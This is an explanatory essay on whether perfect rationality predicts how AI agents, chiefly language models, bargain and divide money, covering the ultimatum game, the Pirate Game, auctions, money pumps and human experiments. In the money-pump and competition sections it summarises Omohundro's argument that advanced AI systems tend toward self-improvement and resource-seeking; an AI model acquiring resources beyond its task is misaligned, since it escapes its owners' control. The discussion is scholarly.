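# Perfect Rationality as a Model of How AI Agents Bargain and Divide Resources

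## Perfect rationality and the games used to test it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Examples include wage talks, auctions, elections, and two parties agreeing on how to divide a sum of money. To predict how a division will end, game theorists usually assume perfectly rational players, who want as much as possible for themselves, never miscalculate, and know this about one another. People in experiments often fall short of this ideal or depart from it on purpose. AI agents are AI systems that make choices in a game or a market, for themselves or for a person. They raise the question again of whether real players will divide a sum as game theory predicts perfectly rational ones would.

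Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, which they called mythical. Early results with language models do not consistently match this ideal. According to the survey of earlier work in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the models tend to reject low offers, as people do, unless instructed to maximise, and how closely they resemble people varies with the model and the prompt.

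### Four assumptions

Perfect rationality is a bundle of four assumptions, which are worth separating because they fail for different reasons.

A player has consistent preferences if they can rank the possible outcomes and stick to that ranking. Someone who prefers $6 to $5 and $5 to $4 also prefers $6 to $4, even when the same offer is worded differently. The assumption does not specify which outcomes the player likes.

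The assumption that players care only about their own payoffs fills that gap. Under it, a player who can have $1 or nothing takes the dollar, whatever the other side gets. Game theory itself does not require this assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that the consequence of a game can be winning or feeling guilt as well as money, and the mathematics needs only the players' own valuation of it. So a player who refuses the dollar because a nine-to-one split disgusts him may be perfectly consistent, and a theorist could include that disgust in his payoffs. But a theorist with this much freedom can accommodate almost any choice after the fact. Experimenters therefore usually equate payoffs with the money or points at stake, and an equilibrium prediction then describes what players will do if they care only about money or points.

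Faultless calculation means that a player finds the best move whenever there is one, however long the search. Most adults can do this at noughts and crosses. Chess also has a best line of play in principle, but nobody can compute it, and even a player who badly wants to win will make mistakes.

Common knowledge is the least familiar of the four requirements. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that nobody else knows. The fact becomes common knowledge once a student announces it aloud. Perfect rationality requires common knowledge that every player has consistent preferences, cares only about his own payoff and calculates without error.

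This last requirement strongly affects the size of an offer. Suppose a proposer can offer either $1 or $3 out of $10, and believes the other side will refuse $1 half of the time but will always take $3. Offering $1 is then worth $4.50 on average to the proposer, and offering $3 is worth $7, so a wholly selfish proposer that calculates without error offers $3. The role of beliefs also makes behaviour hard to interpret. An agent that offers half may dislike unequal splits, may have miscalculated, or may expect the other side to refuse anything less, and we can't tell which from the offer alone.

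### Equilibrium in the ultimatum game

Many of the tests use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a split of a sum of money. The responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Suppose the sum is $10 and can only be split in whole dollars.

The basic tool for solving such a game is the Nash equilibrium. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that players act independently, without collaborating or communicating. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A strategy is a complete plan, so the responder's must cover every possible offer. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything below $5 and the proposer offers $5. A lower offer would leave the proposer with nothing, and the responder does best to take the $5, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The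 same is true if the responder's minimum and the proposer's offer are both $2, or both $8. Every whole-dollar split of the $10 is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, so the concept alone cannot rule any of them out.

Most of these equilibria depend on a dubious threat to refuse. Once offered $2, a responder who cares only about money loses by turning it down. Game theorists call such a threat empty and exclude it by using a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The plan to refuse $2 fails this test even if nobody ever offers $2.

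To find a subgame-perfect equilibrium, one normally uses backward induction, that is, one solves the game from its last move to its first. The responder moves last. Any offer of $1 or more beats nothing, so the responder accepts it. At $0 the responder is indifferent, and the method allows either answer. If the responder would refuse $0, the proposer offers $1 and keeps $9; if the responder would accept it, the proposer keeps the whole $10. Economists seldom fuss about the difference. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, an experiment with six language models, describe the equilibrium simply as one where the proposer keeps nearly everything and the responder accepts. (Human proposers give away a little over 40 per cent on average.)

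David Hume used this reasoning in 1740, long before it was called backward induction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he applied it to two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest and whose corn ripens at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later sees that her neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once his own crop is in. So she does not help him, he does not help her, and both lose corn that they could have saved. Backward induction can thus lead to an outcome that is worse for every player than another possible outcome.

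### Five pirates and a hundred coins

The ultimatum game has only two moves. The Pirate Game, in which ranked players take turns to propose a split and everyone votes, demands a much longer chain of reasoning. Stewart, in *A Puzzle for Pirates*, a column in the May 1999 issue of *Scientific American*, solved it for ten pirates by building up from two. Five are enough to show the method. Call them A to E, from the most senior to the most junior, and give them 100 gold coins. The rules are these:

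- The most senior pirate still aboard proposes a division, and all the pirates vote on it, including the proposer.
- The proposer has the casting vote, so half of the votes will do. If the proposal fails, the crew throws the proposer overboard and the next pirate makes a proposal.
- Nobody can split a coin.
- No pirate trusts another to keep a promise, so side deals are worthless.
- Each pirate wants first of all to survive, and after that to get as much gold as possible.
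- Where the gold is equal, a pirate prefers to see someone else go overboard.
- The rules, the order of seniority and the rationality of every pirate are common knowledge.

The analysis starts with the case where only D and E are aboard. D proposes to keep all 100 coins, votes for the proposal and wins on the casting vote, so E gets nothing.

When C is added, he needs two votes out of three. If C were gone, D would take all 100 coins and E would get nothing, so E will vote for C's proposal in return for one coin. C can't offer D more than the 100 coins D would get without him. C therefore proposes 99 for himself, 0 for D and 1 for E.

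When B proposes, there are four voters, and he needs one vote besides his own. D would get nothing from C's proposal, so B can win D's vote with one coin. Winning E's vote would take two coins, because E would get one from C's proposal and, for equal gold, would rather see B drown. B therefore proposes 99 coins for himself, none for C, one for D and none for E.

A needs two votes besides his own. C and E would get nothing from B's proposal, so one coin each is enough to win their votes, whereas D's vote would cost two coins and B's a hundred. A therefore proposes 98 coins for himself, one each for C and E, and nothing for B and D. The proposal passes by three votes to two.

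| Pirates aboard | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, E | | | | 100 | 0 |
| C, D, E | | | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, D, E | | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 98 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A is protected because the pirates can't trust one another's promises. B would like to offer E ten coins to vote against A, but E knows that once A is gone, B will need only D's vote and will give E nothing. A vote costs one coin because pirates who would get the same amount either way prefer to throw the proposer overboard. If they voted in favour instead, every proposer could keep all 100 coins. The wish to survive changes nothing here, since every proposer has enough gold to buy the votes he needs. It starts to decide votes when the crew is too large for the gold to go round.

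The pirate game relies most heavily on common knowledge. Stewart's condition is that the pirates are "rational and know that the other pirates are also rational", which is too weak if taken literally. A's proposal is safe only if A knows that E knows that B knows that D knows that C knows that E knows that D would keep everything. Each link in that chain is a vote or a proposal that a pirate has to foresee. This game needs six layers of knowledge, while the ultimatum game needs only one, because the proposer has to know that the responder will take the money but the responder need not know anything about the proposer.

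*Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in any game of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The Pirate Game meets this condition only if the pirates vote openly, one after another, because simultaneous votes allow other equilibria. The theorem does not establish that any actual players have common knowledge of rationality, and people could differ in this respect from copies of one program.

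### Language models as players

In most of the recent experiments the players are language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, which they learn to do from an enormous body of mostly human writing. Developers then use alignment training to make the models helpful and harmless, often using feedback from people who judge their answers. To make a model an agent, an experimenter describes a game in a written prompt and treats the reply as a move. One of Araujo and Uhlig's prompts begins: "You have $10 to distribute between yourself and another artificial intelligence model." They gave each model each version of the prompt 50 times, with no memory of earlier runs. Other AI agents learn a game by playing it, often against copies of themselves, with the score as their only goal.

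Language models are not usually trained to aim for equilibrium play. They learn from human writing, in which many people refuse insulting offers, and training for helpfulness may favour generosity. Either stage could weaken an agent's concern for its own payoff. It is also unclear what that payoff is. When a model advises a person, that person has money at stake, but when it plays on its own behalf, its payoff is just a number in a prompt. Araujo and Uhlig tested both arrangements, and an agent may treat them differently.

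### What counts as a good prediction

Game theorists use their theory both to advise players and to predict what they will do. Advice can be good even if nobody follows it, so only the predictive use can be tested by observing how agents behave. The claim that perfect rationality is a sound model for predicting AI agents can mean four different things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

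It may mean that the theory predicts exact outcomes, such as A keeping 98 coins and the responder accepting $1. A regular departure from either would then count as a failure.

A more modest claim is that the theory predicts the direction of change when a rule changes. If the casting vote is removed, so that a pirate needs more than half of the votes, A's equilibrium share falls from 98 coins to 97. D could no longer win a vote against E, so D supports C for free to stay alive. B must then buy two votes at one coin each, and A must pay three coins in total for the two votes he needs. An agent in A's place that keeps only 60 coins under the original rules would still be consistent with this claim if it keeps fewer without the casting vote. The theory sometimes predicts no change. Araujo and Uhlig note that, in standard theory, the percentage split should be the same for $10 as for $10,000.

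Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) ran a test of this kind on ten language models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. In the dictator game, the proposer decides the split and the other player has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, so a proposer who fears rejection has a reason to offer more, yet only five of the ten models did. This suggests weak strategic reasoning, but it does not quite refute the equilibrium, because a proposer who is certain that one dollar will be accepted has hardly any reason to offer more.

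Someone could also concede that today's agents miss the equilibrium but argue that better ones will approach it. Testing this claim requires a series of increasingly capable agents and attention to the responders they face. Against a responder who refuses $1 half the time, a proposer that gets better at making money will settle on offering $3, however capable it becomes. The proposer has reason to lower its offer to $1 only if responders also change and it comes to expect that change.

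Finally, the equilibrium can serve as a benchmark for scoring play, even if no one ever reaches it. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, played the Pirate Game with ten pirates and 100 coins. The best opening proposal is to keep 96 coins and give one each to the pirates ranked third, fifth, seventh and ninth. The model's agents failed to propose this and often voted wrongly, but the model still scored 80.6 on the game, so an agent can score fairly well while making many mistakes.

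Such a benchmark also depends on a correct solution. Under the paper's rule, a voter accepts two or more coins, refuses zero, and accepts one only if the voter's rank and the proposer's are both odd or both even. This is wrong for the pirate next in line, who should reject two coins for the chance to propose and keep 96.

There are three views on how well this carries over to AI agents. The first is that rational-agent theory suits machines better than it ever suited people, because designers can build a machine to pursue a goal and keep improving its calculations. The second is that modellers have to start from the observed behaviour of AI agents, as they learned to do with people. This view fits Araujo and Uhlig's call for careful testing before anyone deploys such agents in economic settings. The third is that even perfect rationality often yields no single prediction, because many games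 have several equilibria. In those games, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equilibrium concept "no longer gives an obvious answer".

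## The case that rational-agent theory fits machines better than people

Economists made this case long before language models existed. In *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, Varian (1995) accepted the common criticism that game theory takes a "hyper-rational" view of people. He replied that this view might suit software agents, which presumably calculate much better than people do, and that they might be the theory's most exciting application. Twenty years later, Parkes and Wellman reviewed progress towards such an agent, which they named *machina economicus*. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), Parkes said that AI and economics share the idea of rationality and a language of utility and probability.

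Supporters of this view give four arguments. Machines calculate better than people; designers can give them explicit goals; an agent with inconsistent preferences loses money to anyone who notices the inconsistency; and competition drives out agents that earn less. None of these arguments establishes common knowledge of rationality, which the equilibrium prediction also depends on.

### Better calculation

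Calculation matters most in long games. A pirate who can reason only two steps ahead will not find the proposal that keeps 98 coins, whereas a short program can solve the game for five pirates or fifty. The ultimatum game requires hardly any calculation. Someone who refuses $1 out of $10 already knows that $1 is more than nothing, and calculating faster would not change the decision. Machines' advantage in calculation is therefore a reason to expect them to do better than people in the Pirate Game, but not a reason to expect them to accept low offers.

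The argument also applies more easily to the software of 1995 than to language models. Varian was thinking of programs that calculate a bid for their owner. A language model generates its move the same way it generates any other text, and GPT-3.5's mistakes in the Pirate Game show that a model can be inaccurate even when the computer it runs on is accurate.

An agent that calculates perfectly can still go wrong if it starts from a false belief. Varian's example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. One bidder values the item at $1 and the other at $2. If the second wrongly believes that the first values it at 50 cents, the second will bid just over 50 cents and lose if the first bids more. The item then goes to the bidder who values it less.

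Varian's remedy was a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Your bid decides whether you win, but not what you pay. If you value the item at $2, bidding more can only win you extra auctions in which the price is above $2, and bidding less can only lose you auctions you would have won at a profit. Bidding exactly $2 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do.

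The same idea works for dividing several items. In another of Varian's examples, two buyers want three identical units. The first buyer values one unit at 10, a second at 8 and a third at 5, and the other buyer's values are 9, 7 and 6. Both report their values to a central program, which chooses the division with the highest total value: two units to the first buyer, worth 18, and one to the second, worth 9. Each buyer then pays the value the other loses because of them. Without the first buyer, the second would have had all three units, worth 22, instead of one worth 9, so the first pays 13. The second pays 5 by the same calculation and gains 4. If the second buyer exaggerates and claims that a second unit is worth 9 instead of 7, they get two units, which are worth 16 to them, but they pay 13 and their gain falls to 3.

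Under these rules, a buyer doesn't need to judge whether the other buyer is rational, so the most demanding of the four assumptions is unnecessary. The assumption that each buyer cares about its own payoff is still needed. If the second buyer simply wanted the first to pay more, it could report 7.9 instead of 7 for a second unit, which would raise the first buyer's bill without changing who gets what. Many bargaining games also have no designer to make them this easy. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer's best offer still depends on what it thinks the responder will refuse.

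### Goals that a designer can write down

A computer program is literally a complete strategy in the game theorist's sense, which few people have when they start a game. Zlotkin and Rosenschein based their case on this fit between programs and the theory in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*. They studied machines that different companies have programmed to pursue different goals, and they called game theory's idealised player "an imperfect model of human behavior, but one that is quite appropriate for computers". Each of their agents has its own utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and would not in general accept a lower number to raise the total for everyone.

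If designers can write down an agent's goal, they can choose whether the agent fits the assumption that players care only about their own payoff. A company that wants its purchasing agent to save money can leave out any dislike of unequal splits, but it could also include one. Designers could therefore build selfish agents, but we need a further reason to think that they will.

An agent's goal is also spelled out only for its owner. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars approaching an intersection. Each can infer the other's goal from its lane, but not how much getting through first is worth to the other. Varian thought this kind of secrecy was essential for purchasing agents but hard to keep, because an agent has to know the most its owner would pay, and a seller who learns that figure can charge exactly that.

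Varian also warned about agents that are too simple. Suppose a selling agent will accept any offer above $60, the lowest price its owner would take. A buyer willing to pay $100 can start at zero, raise the bid a dollar at a time, and get the item for $61. The agent follows the same rule as the responder in the equilibrium of the ultimatum game, which is to accept anything better than the alternative. No rule does better when there is only one offer, but if the buyer can bid again, this one reveals the seller's lowest price. He pointed to a real auction with a similar weakness. In 1993 a company called Ucom won an Australian satellite-television licence with a bid of A$212 million, defaulted, and turned out to be the next-highest bidder as well. After several more defaults it paid A$117 million.

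Nobody writes a language model's utility function. An owner can state a goal in the prompt, but the model also has preferences from its training. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tries to measure these by treating the scores that a model assigns to the options on a menu, before it picks one, as an index of utility. The recovered preferences varied enough to imply different rankings of the same risky portfolios. The paper warns that anyone who delegates an allocation decision to a model also delegates authority to its preferences. This is a serious problem for the argument from explicit goals, at least until someone shows that a plain instruction overrides the preferences from training.

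### Money pumps

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, and that systems which do so will come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to act as economic theory says a rational agent would. This argument does not depend on designers wanting rational agents. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

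The usual argument that a system should have consistent preferences is the money pump. In this example, an agent prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap a contract for one it prefers. It starts with A and $100. A trader offers it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts each swap because it prefers the new contract, and it ends up with A again and $97. After 33 rounds it has $1 left.

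In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind. A familiar objection is that an agent with any foresight would see the trap by backward induction. If the agent ever holds B, it will accept the last swap and finish with A and $97. Swapping C for B therefore means ending up with A and less money, and the agent prefers C to A. So it stops at C, having paid $1 for one swap that it wanted. Its preferences are still circular, but the trader can't get it to complete the cycle. Gustafsson concedes that foresight blocks the standard pump but replies that other versions exploit agents with foresight too. He also rejects the suggestion that an agent could escape by making a plan and sticking to it.

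The mathematics that people often cite alongside these arguments does not fully support them. According to the best-known theorem about utility, an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of the axioms, independence, requires that if you prefer $5 to $4, you also prefer a coin toss for $5 or nothing to a coin toss for $4 or nothing. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that this theorem makes no reference to exploitation. The separate claim that an agent will lose money unless it obeys the axioms rests on money-pump arguments, whose premises are open to dispute.

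The connection is tighter for beliefs. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that is explicitly about sure loss. Suppose a proposer puts the chance that the responder will accept an offer at 60 per cent and the chance that it will refuse at 50 per cent, and will bet at those odds. A trader can sell it two tickets, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the responder accepts and one for 50 cents that pays $1 if the responder refuses. The proposer spends $1.10 and gets back exactly $1 either way. De Finetti proved that a trader can construct such a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, against an agent if and only if the agent's stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

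*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word is bound to state incoherent probabilities and have intransitive preferences, which can run in a circle as in the money pump. If this is right, perfect rationality cannot describe language models exactly. It could still be a good approximation, because a guarantee that an inconsistency exists somewhere does not tell us how often a trader could find one or how much the model would lose. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues that constructed both Dutch books and money pumps against language models, and that reduced the violations by correcting the models' outputs afterwards.

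That fits a more modest version of Omohundro's argument, in which owners have a reason to fix exploitable agents. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses his original thesis, finds strong evidence that an AI system *could* develop these drives, but says that the claim that it very likely *would* needs more assumptions. A prediction about how AI agents bargain depends on that second claim.

### Competition between agents

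If agents that earn more attract more owners, and the rest disappear, the designers' intentions hardly matter. Zlotkin and Rosenschein come close to this argument when they discuss open systems, in which new agents keep arriving with their own strategies. They argue that when the rules make one strategy best for every individual, the resulting behaviour can resist invasion by other strategies. They meant this as advice to the people who write the rules, and did not claim to have observed it in a market.

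Whether competition leads to the equilibrium depends on what the agents know about each other. Imagine a population of responders facing proposers that keep as much as they can. If the proposers can't tell the responders apart and offer everyone $1, responders that accept earn $1 and those that refuse earn nothing, so refusers die out. But if each proposer can see which responder it faces, a responder known to refuse anything below $5 gets offers of $5, while one known to accept anything gets $1. Competition then favours the responder that will turn money down. Its threat to refuse can be credible, because a program that others can inspect may have no way to back down.

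Competition on earnings also requires buyers who can see the earnings. A firm might choose a language model for its price or the quality of its writing and never learn that another model would have got better terms from a supplier. Owners in a trading market see profits every day, so they can more easily weed out poor bargainers.

### Consistent agents that want equal splits

A deeper objection is that agents could become consistent and still not bargain as the theory predicts. Suppose an agent values any split of $10 at its own share minus 60 cents for every dollar of difference between the two shares. As a proposer it offers half, because an even split is worth 5 to it and keeping $9 is worth only 4.20 (9 minus 4.80). As a responder it accepts $3, which is worth 0.60, but refuses $2, which is worth −1.60, because refusing is worth zero. The agent departs from the equilibrium prediction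 in both roles, even though it attaches one number to every outcome and always chooses the higher number, so its preferences cannot run in a circle and a money pump will not work on it.

Andrews, one of the more sympathetic recent writers on rationality in language models, fully accepts this point. He writes that a model that passes every test of consistency has well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function, but that both "could be terrible". He proposes that developers measure violations of the axioms and penalise them in training, and use other methods to determine the model's preferences.

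A defender can reply by putting the agent's actual preferences into the game. If both players dislike inequality as much as the agent above, and both know it, backward induction correctly predicts a $5 offer. To avoid fitting the payoffs to the behaviour after the fact, the defender has to estimate the preferences from one set of choices and use them to predict another. This requires consistent choices, because an agent whose choices contradict one another has no utility function to estimate. Andrews similarly suggests that after an agent passes a test, one could work out which utility functions fit its choices. But a defender who replies this way has given up the claim that AI agents will divide money as selfish players would.

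Omohundro's argument suggests a way to keep that claim. *AI prediction case study 5* describes how a system with a single goal could come to seek resources, since resources help with almost any goal, and says that only specially tailored or unusual goals would safely prevent this. An agent that wants money to cure a disease will take $1 over nothing, just as a selfish agent would. The argument works well for goals that lie outside the game, but not for an agent that cares about the division itself, because a larger share doesn't help an agent that wants equal shares. Such a goal might count as specially tailored, but alignment training is an attempt to tailor goals, and it could produce a preference for fairness that nobody asked for.

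### Tests of consistency

The distinction between consistency and selfishness matters for interpreting a well-known early experiment. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to spend, covering risk, time, food and social preferences, and checked whether its choices were consistent with one another.

A small example shows what such a test can detect. An agent gets 12 tokens to turn into dollars for itself and for someone else. In the first round, a dollar for itself costs one token and a dollar for the other party costs two. In the second round, the prices are reversed.

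| Agent | First round: itself / other | Second round: itself / other | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | $12 / $0 | $6 / $0 | Yes |
| Always splits equally | $4 / $4 | $4 / $4 | Yes |
| Gives more when giving is dear | $2 / $5 | $5 / $2 | No |

The last agent's choices contradict each other. In the first round it could have had $5 for itself and $2 for the other for 9 of its 12 tokens, but it chose $2 for itself and $5 for the other. In the second round it chose $5 for itself and $2 for the other, although its first-round choice would have cost only 9 of its 12 tokens. No stable ranking in which more money is better can explain both choices, so they violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Economists measure the size of a violation by shrinking the budgets in the comparisons until the contradiction disappears. This agent's budgets have to shrink from 12 tokens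 to 9, which gives it a score of 0.75. The other two agents score a perfect 1.

According to Andrews, GPT-3.5's average scores were above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than those of people in comparable experiments. These scores are good evidence that the model made simple choices consistently. They don't show that it was selfish, because an agent that always splits equally would have scored at least as well. They also don't measure strategic skill, because choosing from a budget involves no opponent to predict. Andrews adds that harder tests might find more contradictions, since the experiment used only two goods at a time and a fairly small number of budgets.

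Later test results are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) put ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models through choice experiments designed for people. The models generally had transitive preferences. The exceptions were all among the Chat and Instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. People would be most likely to use these versions as agents, so the training that makes a model usable may sometimes also make it less consistent.

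Andrews summarises several more studies. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, though fewer when models reasoned more before answering. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfied such axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) then tested preferences more severely and found that a good deal of incoherence remained. Andrews treats the matter as contested. He also reports Wen's (2025) finding that giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its budget choices substantially less consistent. This is a problem for the argument from explicit goals, because assigning a role in a prompt is a common way to turn a model into an agent.

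Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as the same choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to features that should make no economic difference. Perfect rationality requires both, so an agent that changes its answer when someone rewords the offer is not perfectly rational, even if it ranks sums of money correctly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of choice. It also notes that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, and a language model that takes on a new role with every prompt may not be one. Andrews advises testing for consistency within a fixed role and not expecting it across roles.

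### What this position predicts

If rational-agent theory fits machines better than people, telling a capable agent to maximise its own money should remove generosity and spite from its play. It should accept an offer of $1 in a single ultimatum game, whoever trained it and however the prompt describes the game. Someone who models AI agents from observed behaviour would expect some human habits to survive the instruction and the prompt's wording to affect how the agent plays.

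The position also predicts that machines will follow the theory much more closely than people in games that require long calculations, such as the Pirate Game, at least if the agents can do the calculations. The same should be true in auctions with a dominant strategy, where a sound agent should report its true value from the first round without needing to learn anything about its rivals.

This argument's riskiest prediction is that agents from different developers should come to bargain alike, even if they began with different habits, where owners can see what their agents earn and replace the poor earners. A given game should then end in much the same division whichever of these agents play it. People who think perfect rationality often yields no single prediction would expect this only in games with one equilibrium. In games with several, two groups of equally capable agents could settle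 on different divisions and stay there.

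## The case from human behaviour

Someone who models AI agents from observed behaviour starts with people, because economists have studied people longest and language models learn from what people write. More than forty years of experiments show that people don't divide money as the equilibrium predicts, so we should not expect agents trained on human writing and human approval to do so either. This inference depends a good deal on why people depart from the equilibrium.

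*Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* (Camerer, 1997) sets out the method that this position borrows. A researcher picks a game in which standard theory makes a bold prediction. If people depart from that prediction, the researcher looks for plausible explanations and extends the theory to include them.

### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, in *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining*. They paired 42 students in Cologne and gave each pair between 4 and 10 marks to divide. The proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and seven of the 21 offered half. When the students played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and responders refused more often.

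Later experiments had similar results. A 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 per cent, with responders rejecting 16 per cent of offers. The rejection rate is low mainly because proposers seldom make very low offers. According to Camerer's review, responders reject offers below 20 per cent about half the time.

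Refusals challenge the theory more than generous offers do. A responder doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do, so one who chooses nothing over $1 either cares about something besides money or has misunderstood a very simple choice. Generous offers are harder to interpret, because responders refuse low offers so often that even a wholly selfish proposer would benefit from offering more.

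The dictator game gives some idea of how much of proposers' generosity comes from fear of refusal. The other player can't refuse in this game, but proposers still give away 20 to 30 per cent on average, according to Camerer, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in the ultimatum game. Fear of refusal therefore seems to account for a little under half of the usual ultimatum offer, and selfishness doesn't explain the rest.

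Responders also care how a split came about. Camerer cites an experiment by Blount in which people accepted uneven splits more readily from a chance device than from a proposer who stood to gain. The money was the same in both cases, so a dislike of unequal amounts can't fully explain why people reject uneven splits.

How much people offer in the ultimatum game varies a lot between societies. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich and colleagues, 2001) reports results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru, who hardly ever refused an offer, to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in groups that traded more in markets and cooperated more outside the family. The selfish model fitted none of the societies, but no single alternative fitted them all,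 so human behaviour is a less definite benchmark than the student experiments suggest.

### Fairness and limited calculation

The ultimatum game is too short to show how well people calculate. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) used a three-round bargaining game in which two players take turns making offers and the sum shrinks after each refusal. An earlier report on this line of work, *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer and Johnson, 1993), gives the amounts as $5.00 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. If the third offer is refused, both players get nothing.

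Backward induction starts with that third offer, which the opening player makes. The other player would accept almost nothing rather than nothing, so the opener would keep the whole $1.25. In the second round, the other player divides $2.50 and must offer the opener $1.25 to avoid a refusal, keeping the remaining $1.25. Foreseeing this, the opener offers $1.25 in the first round and keeps $3.75. An equal split would give each player $2.50.

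People offered other people $2.11 on average. They might have wanted to be fair, or they might not have worked out that $1.25 was enough. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters had some subjects bargain with a computer program and told them it would play the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Subjects had little reason to be fair to the program, which has no feelings and doesn't spend its winnings, and they didn't need to worry that it would reject a profitable offer out of spite. Anyone who could do the calculation should therefore have offered it $1.25, unless they wanted to be fair even to a machine.

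Subjects offered the program $1.84. The experimenters then taught them backward induction, and the average offer dropped to $1.22.

| Who was bargaining | Average offer | Difference from $1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people with each other | $2.11 | +$0.86 |
| Untrained people with the program | $1.84 | +$0.59 |
| Trained people with the program | $1.22 | −$0.03 |
| Trained people with untrained people | about $1.68 | +$0.43 |

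Replacing the human opponent with a program lowered the offer by 27 cents, and instruction lowered it by another 62 cents. On these figures, limited computation explains about 70 per cent of the total drop. Johnson and colleagues likewise concluded that the departure from equilibrium came mostly from limited computation and partly from fairness.

They also had more direct evidence of how subjects were thinking. The screen hid the amount at stake in each round until the subject opened a box with the mouse, and the software recorded which boxes each subject opened and for how long. Anyone doing backward induction has to look at the third amount before deciding what to do about the second. Crawford (2001), in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, reports that trained subjects tended to search in this order and untrained subjects did not. He also reports that subjects whose searches were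 closer to this order made decisions closer to the equilibrium. A taste for fairness alone seems unlikely to produce that pattern.

The 70 per cent figure depends on which cause the experimenters remove first. In a further treatment, Johnson and colleagues had trained subjects bargain with untrained ones, and offers ended up halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11, or about $1.68. By this measure, instruction removed only half of the gap between people's offers and the equilibrium. The remaining 43 cents may reflect fairness, or a sensible fear that an untrained opponent would refuse $1.25. The comparison is rough, since the average may include offers by untrained players. Teaching people the method may also have hinted at the offer the experimenters wanted. Still, on both calculations, a substantial part of the gap appears to come from people failing to work the game out.

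Another experiment undermines the defence that backward induction works once the payoffs include people's actual preferences. As Crawford describes it, Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues compared bargaining games of one and two rounds, each of which their subjects played 20 times. Backward induction predicts that people will play the last round of a long game exactly as they would play a short game with the same payoffs. But proposers demanded less in the second round of a two-round game than in an equivalent one-round game. The design allowed for preferences about what other players earn, so adding fairness to the payoffs doesn't repair the prediction.

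### Dividing a sum by majority vote

The Pirate Game differs from these two-person games because the proposer needs only some of the votes. Experimenters have studied this feature extensively, mostly with a game that Baron and Ferejohn devised in 1989 as a model of legislatures. A randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a sum, and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the sum may shrink, and the next proposer is again chosen at random.

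Suppose five members need three votes to pass a proposal, and the sum does not shrink when one fails. After a failure, all five are in the same position before the next draw, so each can expect a fifth of the money. The proposer therefore gives two members 20 per cent each for their votes, keeps 60 per cent, and gives the other two nothing. (This is the solution when players ignore the history of earlier rounds. Otherwise, many other divisions are also equilibria.) Pirate A also buys the two votes he needs, but for only a coin each.

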